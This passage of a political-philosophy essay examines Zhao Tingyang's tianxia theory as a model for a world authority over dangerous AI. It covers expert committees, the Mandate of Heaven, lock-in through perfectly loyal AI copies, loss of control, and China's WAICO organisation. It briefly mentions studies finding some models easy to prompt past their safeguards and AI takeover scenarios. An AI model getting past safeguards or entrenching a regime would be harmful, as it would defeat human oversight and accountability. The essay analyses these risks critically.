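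Pfannkuche found this account of legitimacy circular, because "the people's hearts" turn out to mean universal agreement, which Zhao had already called impossible. Pfannkuche advised settling for majorities in most cases and involving as many people as possible in the debate beforehand.

An authority could defend any unpopular ban by claiming that people need the ban and that the authority therefore has their hearts. The older test is harder to abuse, because Shun's supporters visibly left someone else to follow him. But a world authority with no outside has no rival court that people could go to, so their staying under it would not show that they support it.

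### Five votes and three

Zhao takes his decision procedure from the "Great Plan", a chapter of the ancient *Book of Documents*. According to tradition, the chapter records the advice that Jizi, an uncle of the last Shang king, gave to the Zhou king who had just overthrown the Shang. In his 2021 essay *A Feasible Smart Democracy*, Zhao says he thinks later writers compiled the text from Jizi's ideas and the Zhou never used the method.

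When the king has a hard decision to make, he is to consult five "votes": his own opinion, his ministers, the common people, and two divinations, one with a tortoise shell and one with the stalks of a plant. Zhao treats divination as the science of its day, since it took training and people trusted it. He summarises the rules like this:

- If all five agree, the proposal is the best possible choice.
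- If both divinations and only one of the three human votes support it, the king may use it with caution when he has nothing better.
- If one divination opposes it, it might do for a domestic matter but is too risky abroad.
- If both divinations oppose it, it is not feasible, even if every human vote supports it.

Zhao's version simplifies the original. David Ownby, who translated the essay into English, quotes the Victorian scholar James Legge's version, in which the case of the split divinations is narrower. The king and the shell agree, while the stalks, the ministers and the people are all opposed, and the forecast is still good fortune for "internal operations". So the king could act at home even when nearly everyone opposed him. The passage also begins with choosing and appointing the diviners, which was presumably the king's job.

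The modern version drops the king and the ministers, leaving votes by the public, a science committee and a humanities committee. In the first round, every person has one vote in favour and one against, and the option with the best net score wins. In an example Zhao gave Hanafi, option A has 51 per cent for it and 31 per cent against, a net score of 20, and option B has 41 for and 11 against, a net score of 30, so B wins.

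In the second round, the two committees judge whether the public's choice is feasible. If one committee refuses, the proposal is postponed until conditions are right. If both refuse, the public must think of another plan. The committees are not allowed to tell people what to want. Zhao described the system to Hanafi as about half modern democracy, 30 per cent Jizi and 20 per cent Plato's philosopher king. That seems to understate the experts' share, since the 2021 essay gives the knowledge committee "the ultimate power to determine public choices".

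### A ban and a surveillance programme

Suppose scientists want the world authority to ban all AI training above a certain size, but the public likes the new models. The ban gets 30 per cent in favour and 55 per cent against, and the option to carry on as before wins easily. The committees never vote on the ban, because they can block proposals but not make them. They can reject the winning option, but the public then has to propose something else, and companies can continue training large models in the meantime.

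Under Jizi's rules, the ban could have gone ahead, cautiously, if the king and both divinations favoured it, even if the ministers and the people objected. Zhao made the scheme more democratic by removing the king and ministers, but this also made it worse at restraining technologies that people and companies are keen to have, which is what he most wants a tianxia system to do.

The result would be different if large training runs were illegal until somebody approved them, as medium-sized runs are under the MIRI draft. The public would then have to propose each run, and either committee could delay it indefinitely. Zhao does not discuss what happens when no proposal passes, although that determines whether his experts are powerless or nearly all-powerful.

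The net-score rule may also lead to measures too weak to control a dangerous technology. Zhao designed it to stop candidates from winning by dividing people, and it might well improve a presidential election. But if option A in his example is a strict ban and option B a mild one, the mild ban wins although fewer people want it, because fewer people oppose it.

Suppose that after a frightening attack somebody proposes that everyone wear a device like Bostrom's freedom tag, and the public approves it by 65 per cent to 20. The science committee finds that the sensors work, and the humanities committee finds that people would put up with them. The programme passes with what is, in Jizi's terms, the best result a proposal can have, and there is no further stage at which anybody could stop it.

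Zhao lets the committees judge only what is feasible. A professor on the humanities committee who voted down a workable and popular programme because it was unjust would be exceeding that role by choosing for the people. Zhao's theory of credit rights does forbid watching people who have violated nobody's rights, but that protection would have to be in the world constitution. He told Luise Müller in Berlin that he wants knowledge to decide the constitution too, so the right would depend on the same kind of experts.

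Ending the programme would be harder than starting it, because both committees must approve the start but either one can block repeal indefinitely. If the public votes for repeal ten years later, the repeal is itself a proposal and goes to the committees. If either refuses, it waits until conditions are right. A small change to the rules would fix this by making such powers lapse automatically unless the public and both committees renewed them.

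### Who appoints the experts, and who defines the danger

Hanafi asked who would nominate the experts, since they often divide along political lines. Zhao said he was afraid there was no perfect solution, but he would choose experts by reputation, such as leading scientists who have won major prizes. In the 2021 essay he adds that members may not hold important government posts, must publish their personal finances, and cannot serve if their wealth grows without explanation.

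These rules deal with bribery much better than with disagreement. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won both a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award, warns that AI may threaten human survival. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has dismissed such fears. A committee that shared Hinton's views would reach very different decisions from one that shared LeCun's, so whoever draws up the list of eminent people has a large say in the result. Chinese and Western scholars who work in the Confucian tradition have not settled how to choose leaders either. In *Which Political System Is Appropriate for China?* (Zhang and Bell, 2025), Zhang Qianfan argues for elections and Daniel Bell for selection by ability and virtue.

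Zhao also hopes that advanced AI will help the committees by correcting the narrowness of specialists, and he told Hanafi that "super AI" might one day work as an add-on to human minds. These are odd hopes for someone who wants to ban self-aware super-AI. Using AI this way would also give its builders some influence over the committee that regulates them.

The experts would decide what counts as a danger as well as measure it. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, first published in the newspaper *China Daily*, argues that this is itself a form of power. Anyone can measure a nuclear blast, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the worst risk from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence. Each party therefore tends to stress the risk that suits it. Dong says that American talk of existential risk from frontier models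 makes the big American companies look like indispensable partners in controlling it, that Europe's talk of trustworthy AI extends its experience of regulation, and that companies choose safety benchmarks on which they do well.

Dong can push this argument too far. A model's ability to design a pathogen doesn't depend on how anyone defines AI risk, and Dong grants that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential. But the argument fits Zhao's committees closely, because judging what is "feasible" has to include judging what is "safe". If the science committee agreed with Zhao that self-aware AI is the main danger, it would approve tools for hacking or designing pathogens, and anyone who disagreed could not appeal.

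Dong prefers several competing approaches to governance over one framework for the world. A ban on dangerous training, however, needs a single worldwide limit, because companies would otherwise move to wherever the limit was highest. Several bodies could still assess risk under that limit, each with its own staff and money, and each required to publish its reasons when it disagreed with the others. An authority would find it harder to invent a danger, or to overlook one, if rival assessors had access to the same models.

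### Survival and hypothetical consent

Arguments for a singleton mostly rely on its expected results. Bostrom favoured a good one in 2005 because it could solve coordination problems that might otherwise have no solution. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a world authority would cut the chance of human extinction from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but add a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. The authority would then be worth having only if permanent tyranny is less than about 80 per cent as bad as extinction. People will disagree about that, and nobody knows the real percentages.

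Even if a world authority would do more good than harm, it would still need people's consent, just as a surgeon who is certain that an operation would help still needs the patient's permission. Defenders usually reply that people would agree if they understood the danger, an argument called hypothetical consent. Bostrom also thinks that real support could grow if the problems became more noticeable, and that a catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He adds that if a singleton would do more harm than good, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely.

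Hypothetical consent has the same weakness as Zhao's appeal to needs, because somebody else works out what the people would say. The test of 2006 is better, since it depends on what people actually do. In Zhao's first stage, a new ruler has to rescue people from a terrible situation and be welcome to most of them. In the second, he has to keep the kind of order that most people want. An emergency government could pass the first stage easily after an AI disaster, because frightened people will follow almost anyone who offers protection. The second stage matters more, but it means very little unless people can show that they have changed their minds.

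### The Mandate of Heaven

Under the Mandate of Heaven, people showed this by changing rulers. King Xuan of Qi asked Mencius whether a subject might kill his king, as the founders of the Zhou were said to have done. Mencius replied that a man who violates benevolence and righteousness is a mere fellow, so killing him is punishment, not the murder of a king.

Mencius did not give everybody this power. He told the same king that ministers from the royal family should depose a ruler who makes serious mistakes and repeatedly ignores their warnings, while ministers from other families should resign and leave. Pines, in *Envisioning Eternal Empire*, finds that thinkers of Mencius's age, the Warring States period (which ended in 221 BCE), were similarly cautious. They declared devotion to the people but firmly opposed letting the lower classes take part in politics, and they supported an all-powerful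 monarch although they knew that actual rulers were often mediocre.

The doctrine therefore explains when a ruler deserves to fall but provides no procedure for removing him, so removal depends on rebellion and defection. According to the historian Sima Qian, the last Shang king sent 700,000 men (surely an exaggeration) against the Zhou, but they did not want to fight and turned their weapons around to let the Zhou army through. If they had stayed loyal, the Zhou would be remembered, if at all, as failed rebels.

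Rebellion is also a very destructive way to hold a government to account. The Taiping rebels of 1850 to 1864 failed to overthrow the Qing dynasty, and their war killed perhaps 20 million people. Zhao himself says democracy's unique advantage is that it makes violent revolution less likely. He argues that a government with full authority takes the full blame for a disaster, whereas voters who chose an incompetent government can blame only themselves. His own committees would weaken this advantage, because the public would no longer make the final decision.

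Two other features of the Mandate are poorly suited to an AI authority. Zhao writes that the legitimacy of tianxia is absolute, while that of any particular ruler is not. Applied to AI, this would let people dismiss the director of the world authority but never abolish the authority. He also said in Berlin that the virtue that wins the Mandate is more a matter of having created something important for civilization, such as farming or writing, than of personal goodness. By this standard, a company whose superintelligence cured cancer would have a strong claim to rule the world.

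### Two bad kings and the first emperor

The armies of the surrounding states also constrained the Zhou king, because together they could match his own. Traditional histories describe two occasions when a bad king was removed by force. King Li employed a shaman to identify his critics, and killed the people the shaman named. His subjects stopped talking and only exchanged glances in the street. A minister warned him that stopping people's mouths is more dangerous than damming a river. After three years, in 841 BCE, the people rose and drove him out. Ministers governed until he died in exile, and then his son became king.

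Writers centuries later may have improved this story, but it describes close to the best outcome people could hope for under the Mandate. The shaman could not hear everything. The king had somewhere to flee, so nobody needed to kill him, and the dynasty survived.

The other removal, in 771 BCE, went worse. The lord of Shen, whose daughter King You had set aside as queen, joined forces with a people from the west, took the capital and killed the king. The dynasty moved east and never again controlled the larger states. Removing the king took a force strong enough to end the peace he was supposed to keep. Zarrow lists other causes of the decline in Zhao's account: the kings gave away more than they received, ran out of land to hand out, and watched the states enrich themselves. A world authority that kept its members loyal by giving them chips and medicines could run into the same trouble once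 they learned to make their own.

The states then had only one another to keep them in check, and that failed too. Huang's *Welcome To The New Warring States* describes how the strategist Su Qin persuaded several states to unite against Qin, the strongest. Qin exploited their quarrels and conquered them one at a time. In 221 BCE its king became the first emperor and divided the country into provinces under central control.

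Zhao thinks the ideal of tianxia survived this. In Berlin, Sun Xiangchen replied that little more than the name survived. Zhao and colleagues report that Sun called Qin and Han rule despotism in the name of tianxia and attributed the point to Zhao's own book. The Chinese translator, Wang Huimin, added a note objecting that the book does not call those dynasties despotic and partly questions the word. Sun also compared tianxia to Rousseau's general will, which he said was supposed to unite separate individuals but soon gave rise to modern despotism.

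In his reply Zhao said that the Zhou model had lasted about eight hundred years because even the most powerful states wanted to become the new lord of tianxia, not to replace the system. He then discussed Li Si's advice to the first emperor not to restore the Zhou model. He did not address Sun's point about whether the rule that followed was despotic. A reviewer for Asian Review of Books is closer to Sun, and credits Zhao with seeing that later dynasties appropriated the Zhou ideal for their own ends.

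Li Si's advice is the most worrying part of the story for anyone who hopes the winner of an AI race would hand power to a modest world authority. He promised the emperor more power, but he also made the respectable argument that a centralised state would prevent another age of war between the lords. The winner of an AI race would probably hear both arguments, sometimes from advisers who sincerely feared another race.

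The first Qin emperor confiscated the country's weapons and melted them down, and his laws made neighbours answer for one another's crimes. In 209 BCE rain delayed about nine hundred conscripts on their way to a frontier post. According to Sima Qian, they would have faced execution for arriving late and decided they might as well rebel, though Qin legal texts found in 1975 punish lateness only with fines. They fought with sharpened poles, others joined them, and the Qin fell within three years.

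### When rebellion stops working

King Li's subjects and the conscripts of 209 BCE could talk to each other without the government overhearing every word, and the government depended on people like them to fight for it. Something like the freedom tag would end that privacy. AI-run weapons and offices would end the government's dependence on its people, and would also make a coup easier. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states have always had some interest in preserving themselves, but their need for the population held that interest in check. An AI-powered state might treat its people as threats or inconveniences to manage, and its rulers could lose the people's hearts and still have what they needed to rule.

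This would not take superintelligence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as merging large stores of data and relying too much on automation, do not require very advanced or accurate AI. These features also occur outside dictatorships. The study lists "anticipatory repression", or acting against opponents before they have done anything, as a characteristic of authoritarianism. Technically, this is very close to the preventive policing that Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need. The main difference is whom the software looks for, so it matters a great deal who defines the danger.

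Writers on AI use the term "lock-in" for a situation in which nobody can change a regime or its values any longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses several ways this could happen. No regime can be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal, but it could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. They also write that the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time because no other states would compete with it.

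Copied models would also remove the succession problem that Bryan Caplan thinks weakens totalitarian states. In a 2008 essay, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance, which he admitted was a guess, that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it fell to one.

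Decent rulers could also cause lock-in. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that values built into systems of government can outlast the moral understanding that produced them. Many of the most eminent biologists of 1910 supported eugenics, so a knowledge committee chosen by reputation that year might well have approved a worldwide sterilisation programme. Under Zhao's repeal rules, the next generation would have needed the committee's permission to stop it.

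*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autonomous AI agents could break the law and undermine the regime, and the government could not deter them with punishment or win them over with patriotism. AI would also put many people out of work, which endangers a regime whose main claim to rule is economic growth. Whether this forecast or the one of permanently loyal copies is right depends largely on whether engineers can make AI reliably obedient. If they can, unemployed people who turn against the regime will face machines that stay loyal to it. If they cannot, the regime is in danger, but so is everyone else, because this is the loss of control that the authority was supposed to prevent.

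### What a modern substitute would need

A world authority would need to be removable without a revolt. The simplest way is to make its powers expire. If they lapsed every five years, say, unless enough members chose to renew them, opponents would not have to organise anything to end the authority.

A bad authority might ignore the vote, so the members would also need a physical way to stop it. For example, its inspection network and AI systems could run only with digital keys held by nine separate holders in different regions, and at least five holders would have to renew their keys each year. If the authority had an independent 10 per cent chance of corrupting each holder, it would have about one chance in 1,100 of corrupting five or more. But if a single lie, or a single very persuasive AI, would work on all of them or on none, the chance would still be 10 per cent. The holders would therefore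 need their own experts and sources of information, and inspectors inside the authority to make sure that it was not building a second system that could run without the keys.

The authority would also have to depend on people who can refuse orders. If soldiers and officials from many countries carry out its inspections and raids, some of them can decline an outrageous order, as the Shang army did. The authority would have to leave private conversation alone too, since nobody can organise opposition to a government that hears everything. But human staff are slower than machines, and an authority that didn't listen to private conversations would miss some plotters.

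Finally, somebody has to be ready to take over. After King You's death no one could keep the peace, and a world that dismissed its AI authority might lose its only protection against dangerous AI. The authority's leaders would know this and could use it to avoid removal, even after serious misconduct. National inspectorates could enforce the rules while members set up a replacement, provided the inspectorates had practised doing so.

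All these arrangements would also give a reckless state more chances to escape a justified ban. Key holders could shut down an honest inspectorate as well as a tyrannical one, and the states with the largest AI industries would have the strongest motive to persuade them to do so. Continuing inspections for six months after a vote not to renew would help, but it would also give a bad authority six months to look for a way around the locks.

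## Who would stand at the centre: tianxia, China and AI diplomacy

Whoever founds a world authority will have a large say in how anyone can remove it. Many readers of Zhao suspect that the founder would be China. Zhao writes about the whole world, but his history, most of his key terms and his one working example come from China.

### The charge of a new hegemony

Zhao presents his system as a way beyond hegemony, meaning the dominance of one power over the others. William Callahan, a scholar of international politics, was an early critic of this claim. In *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008), he argued that the system is a new hegemony that updates the hierarchy of imperial China. His criticism doesn't depend on Zhao wanting an empire. Zhao promises to turn enemies into friends without conquering them, but Callahan worries that conversion, like conquest, can erase a people's way of life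 if they must become like the centre in order to belong.

Ralph Weber, who complained in Berlin that Zhao shifts between history and ideal, thinks the theory implies that China would be the new core. Zhao doesn't write this, but his whirlpool story gives Weber some support. Only China's whirlpool succeeds in it, and Zhao's work suggests few places where the next one could start.

More recent readers disagree mostly about motives. Zarrow doesn't think Zhao is making excuses for Chinese expansion, while Hopwood-Phillips and Graziani are more suspicious of the scholars and officials who use the word. All three could be right, since others can quote Zhao for their own purposes.

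Zhao replies that the order must belong to everyone, and that he has removed the old hierarchy and the dominance of the centre from tianxia. Part of this reply is correct, because an idea's origin does not determine who benefits from it. Europeans and Americans gave human rights much of their modern form, and people in the colonies then used the idea against European rulers. None of Zhao's three constitutional concepts mentions China. In the first round of his voting scheme, where every person has the same number of votes, China would have about 17 per cent of the total and India slightly more.

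The reply is weaker on how the system would begin. The Zhou set up theirs after winning a war, and Zhao does not say who would set up the next one. The founder would need enormous technical resources to provide the technologies he thinks the system needs, and in late 2026 only the United States and China come close to having them. The founder could just as well be American, and would have the same opportunity as a Chinese founder to write the constitution in its own favour and choose the first experts. Callahan's charge is stronger if it isn't limited to China, because a theory that doesn't specify the founder leaves the centre to whoever is strongest when the system begins.

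### A tianxia without a centre

Xu Jilin, a historian at East China Normal University, accepts much of the charge and tries to revise tianxia to answer it. In *The New Tianxia*, a 2015 essay published in English in 2018, he grants that the old tianxia was a hierarchy arranged around the emperor, and that China's neighbours have reason to fear its return. His version has no centre and no ranks. It combines the old concern for universal values with the modern rule that sovereign states are equal. Those values would be ones that different civilizations come to share, so no single civilization could supply them all.

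Xu describes the result as five circles, each with its own formula:

- The Chinese mainland: one system, different models.
- China's border regions: one nation, different cultures.
- Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan: one civilization, different systems.
- East Asia: one region, different interests.
- The whole world: one world, different civilizations.

Xu's tianxia is meant to have no centre, so it is a little awkward that his map of it starts on the Chinese mainland and works outwards. Many people in Taiwan would also reject the place it gives them. Xu started with the mainland because he was writing for Chinese readers, largely about Chinese problems, but that does not make the map any more neutral for a reader in Nigeria or Peru.

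The larger difficulty for AI is that equal sovereign states may each refuse to accept limits. If one kept training a forbidden model, Xu's order would give the others no new right to stop it. Xu avoids hegemony by leaving out the power over states that Zhao thinks a world authority must have, so his version could not halt a race between two determined countries. Governments also disagree about which AI risks matter most, and his version might still help there. A list of only the dangers every civilization recognises, such as an engineered pandemic, would be short but hard to dismiss as one country's agenda.

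### What Beijing's AI texts ask for

Chinese leaders use the word tianxia, often when quoting old texts. At the United Nations in September 2015, Xi Jinping quoted a line from the *Book of Rites*, *tianxia wei gong*, which means roughly that all under heaven belongs to everyone. The phrase in the official English version was "a world truly shared by all". The line presents the common good as an ideal but does not describe an institution.

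For the world as a whole, Chinese officials prefer the slogan "a community with a shared future for humankind" (人类命运共同体). Hu Jintao included it in his report to the 2012 Communist Party congress, Xi made it central to his foreign policy, and China added it to the preamble of its constitution in 2018. The slogan resembles Zhao's idea that existence presupposes coexistence, but Chinese diplomats do not conclude from this, as he does, that an authority should stand above states.

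The difference is clear in the texts on AI. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, the Chinese government asked anyone supplying AI to another country to respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. It wanted every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, to have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. It also wanted AI to remain under human control, called for testing based on risk levels, and supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

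An equal right to develop AI is nearly the opposite of Zhao's rule that nobody may develop a technology that could end the human species. The two could coexist if governments agreed on a short list of forbidden systems and left everyone free to build the rest. The Initiative contains no such list, and it leaves each government to police its own developers.

The *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that followed in July 2025 has thirteen points. In Xinhua's English text (2025), AI "can also be an international public good". Tianxia is not among the plan's six principles, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) lists as benefit to the people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation.

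Some Chinese institutions come closer to Zhao in their diagnosis. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a study led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, argues that single countries struggle to constrain AI effectively and that none can escape its effects. Zhao shares this premise, but the study proposes a framework centred on the United Nations, which Zhao thinks has too little power over states.

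Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech against technological monopolies. Warwick Powell, an adjunct professor at Queensland University of Technology, praises the speech lavishly in *What Does Xi Jinping's Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?* and sees sovereignty as central to it. He calls its vision "Digital Westphalia", after the peace of 1648 that writers on international relations treat as the origin of the system of independent states. He finds the philosophical roots of Chinese AI policy in Daoism and does not bring in tianxia. Zhao's whole theory attacks the system of independent states, so if Powell has read the speech correctly, Xi was defending what Zhao calls the failed world.

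### The organisation in Shanghai

The day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a year earlier. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists the founders as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. Others soon followed, and on 31 July representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam met China's assistant foreign minister in connection with their countries' signatures.

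SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European office that monitors Chinese technical standards, lists 37 members of WAICO. The United States, India, Japan and all European Union countries are not among them. The 37 members have about 3.3 billion people, roughly 40 per cent of the world's population, and more than two in five of them live in China.

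WAICO is open to any state, whatever its values. Guey and his colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared it in June 2026 with fourteen other AI agreements and bodies. They scored each one by the weight it gives to sovereignty, development and openness, minus the weight it gives to rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN's own AI bodies 0, and the European Union's AI Act −2. They conclude that no existing organisation combines open membership with an agenda that puts development first. Counting safety as a negative is a strange choice for anyone worried about catastrophe, but it describes the politics fairly well, since the bodies that emphasise safety most are made up mainly of rich countries.

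WAICO's openness resembles Zhao's "no outside", but improves on it in one respect, because members can leave, whereas a world with no outside would give them nowhere to go. A departing member must give a year's written notice, as the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras explains in his article-by-article reading of the Agreement.

According to Magliveras (2026), two-thirds of WAICO's members must attend the Council, which tries to reach consensus. If every effort to do so fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend and 14 votes could then be enough. With 37 members, 25 would have to attend and 17 votes could be enough. China has no veto, so the other members could in principle outvote it in its own organisation, but under the MIRI draft China and the United States could each block any decision.

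The Agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that two members would then be enough for a meeting and that a single vote could carry a decision, though only if the other member abstained. If all three voted, any two could outvote the third, even China. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the Agreement. China was the first of 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), so at least two more ratifications were still needed.

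Members have equal votes, but they decide rather little. WAICO, based in Shanghai, is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, share good practice, support open-source software and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. Article 3 confines it to civilian AI, which leaves out the weapons that worry Zhao. The functions Magliveras lists include no inspections, limits on training or penalties. He thinks WAICO might later adopt binding principles without a new treaty, but it would still have no obvious way to enforce them, so in Zhao's terms it is another agora without a polis.

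The official language fits this modest design. In announcing the signing, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) described an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to benefit "all humanity". The announcement does not use the word tianxia or a phrase like "all under heaven", and the Charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members. WAICO therefore gives very little basis for fears that China is building a tianxia system for AI, or for hopes of a world authority over dangerous AI.

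WAICO resembles a club that attracts states by offering them AI models and training. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it attaches no safety conditions, so a member government can accept the help and go on building whatever AI it likes.

### Influence without a veto

States can be formally equal and still have one of them at the centre, and the more serious recent criticism is about influence. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of short assessments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 writes that Beijing uses "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. He thinks institutions matter because they slowly change what governments regard as normal by training officials, setting standards and building networks. He fears that state control of information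 will become normal, justified as "cyber sovereignty".

Caster identifies a drawback of sovereignty that Zhao would recognise. If every state is free from outside interference over AI, a government may use AI to watch its critics, and WAICO has no court where they could complain. A tianxia system that enforced Zhao's credit rights could interfere on their behalf. The Chinese state's actual position protects governments from a world authority, which may reassure a small country but doesn't help its dissidents.

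Money and technology could also give China more weight than its one vote. Members pay annual contributions based on the classes the Universal Postal Union uses, and the Council may accept extra money from governments, companies and individuals if the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. A donor that pays for most of the projects will probably have a say in which ones go ahead. So far the amounts look small. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Even if all of them went to WAICO's other 36 listed members, each would get about 28 a year.

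The models probably matter more. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, expects Chinese norms to spread through infrastructure and software more than through documents. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, sees a plan to make Chinese open-weight models the default worldwide, especially in poorer countries, where price matters more than a slightly better benchmark score. This plan is the nearest thing in Chinese AI policy to Zhao's whirlpool, because countries would come to the centre for something they want.

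China gains some influence by giving away open-weight models, but it also gives up the power to withdraw them, which makes it an unusual centre. Once a Kenyan hospital is running a downloaded model on its own machines, nobody in Beijing can switch it off. Anthropic could withdraw Fable from its users only because the model ran on the company's computers. The hospital would still depend on China for the next version, and perhaps for repairs and chips.

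This independence reduces safety, because nobody can recall a published model that turns out to help people make pathogens. Blablová also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to prompt into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. She hopes WAICO will encourage more rigorous testing, which would be a real contribution and would not require any member to give up sovereignty.

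Xi said in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not a solo performance by one country, according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference High Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*. Like Yanzi's soup, the image leaves open who is in charge.

### Washington, and whoever wins

The same question is easier to answer for the American licence regime, whose centre is the executive branch. American voters can replace the president, companies can sue, and Congress can change the law. These checks are substantial, even though secrecy weakens them. Chinese citizens have nothing comparable, since they cannot vote the Communist Party out of office.

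Foreigners have hardly any of these checks. Kenya has signed the WAICO agreement, and once it ratifies it will have the same vote as China on training courses and technical standards, though little depends on those decisions. It has no vote on whether Kenyans may use the strongest American models. Blablová suggests in CEIAS that Washington's rapidly changing rules, including the brief export licences for Anthropic's models, might make China look like the steadier partner. A government could reasonably conclude this without admiring anything else about Chinese politics.

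Under the American arrangement, Washington at least says openly that it is protecting Americans, so foreigners who object do not have to argue with someone who claims to speak for them. Callahan's worry applies most strongly to centres that claim to act for everyone, and not all of these are Chinese. The Foreign Ministry's phrase "for the benefit of all humanity" closely resembles OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and neither phrase gives outsiders a way to object.

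Critics can still use a universal promise. If Beijing restricted its models, African governments could quote Xi's speech back at him, though a state as powerful as China could ignore them. Colonial subjects quoted European declarations of rights in the same way.

If a singleton came from a technological lead, whoever was ahead would stand at its centre. Bostrom's definition does not require that leader to be accountable, whether it is an elected government, a party leadership or a company board. The leader might choose to share control, and Bostrom's 2025 proposal for companies with shareholders in many countries would share it in advance. Without some such arrangement, the laws in force before the race would bind the winner only as far as others could still enforce them. WAICO's voting rules would not bind a Chinese laboratory that won. A judge in California would have to rely on officials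 to enforce the law against an American winner, and the laboratory's machines might already be doing those officials' work.

Amodei proposes that democratic governments and industry should set the pace together, which would widen the American centre to include allies. Entry would depend on shared values, however, and this would exclude most of WAICO's members. Britain's Manchester Compact would reach more widely, through the G20, but without an inspectorate it would create hardly any centre.

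Outsiders have more influence over Washington and Beijing through the supply of chips than through any of these plans. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the most advanced AI chips, which require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Netherlands, Taiwan, and the Japanese and German firms that supply their chip industries with materials and optics could together slow down American or Chinese AI laboratories, somewhat as two large Zhou states could face down the king. Taiwan could hardly use this power against Washington because it relies on the United States for its defence, and the Dutch have mostly used theirs on Washington's side, by restricting sales to China. Washington and Beijing are spending heavily on chip factories at home so that they will need these suppliers less.
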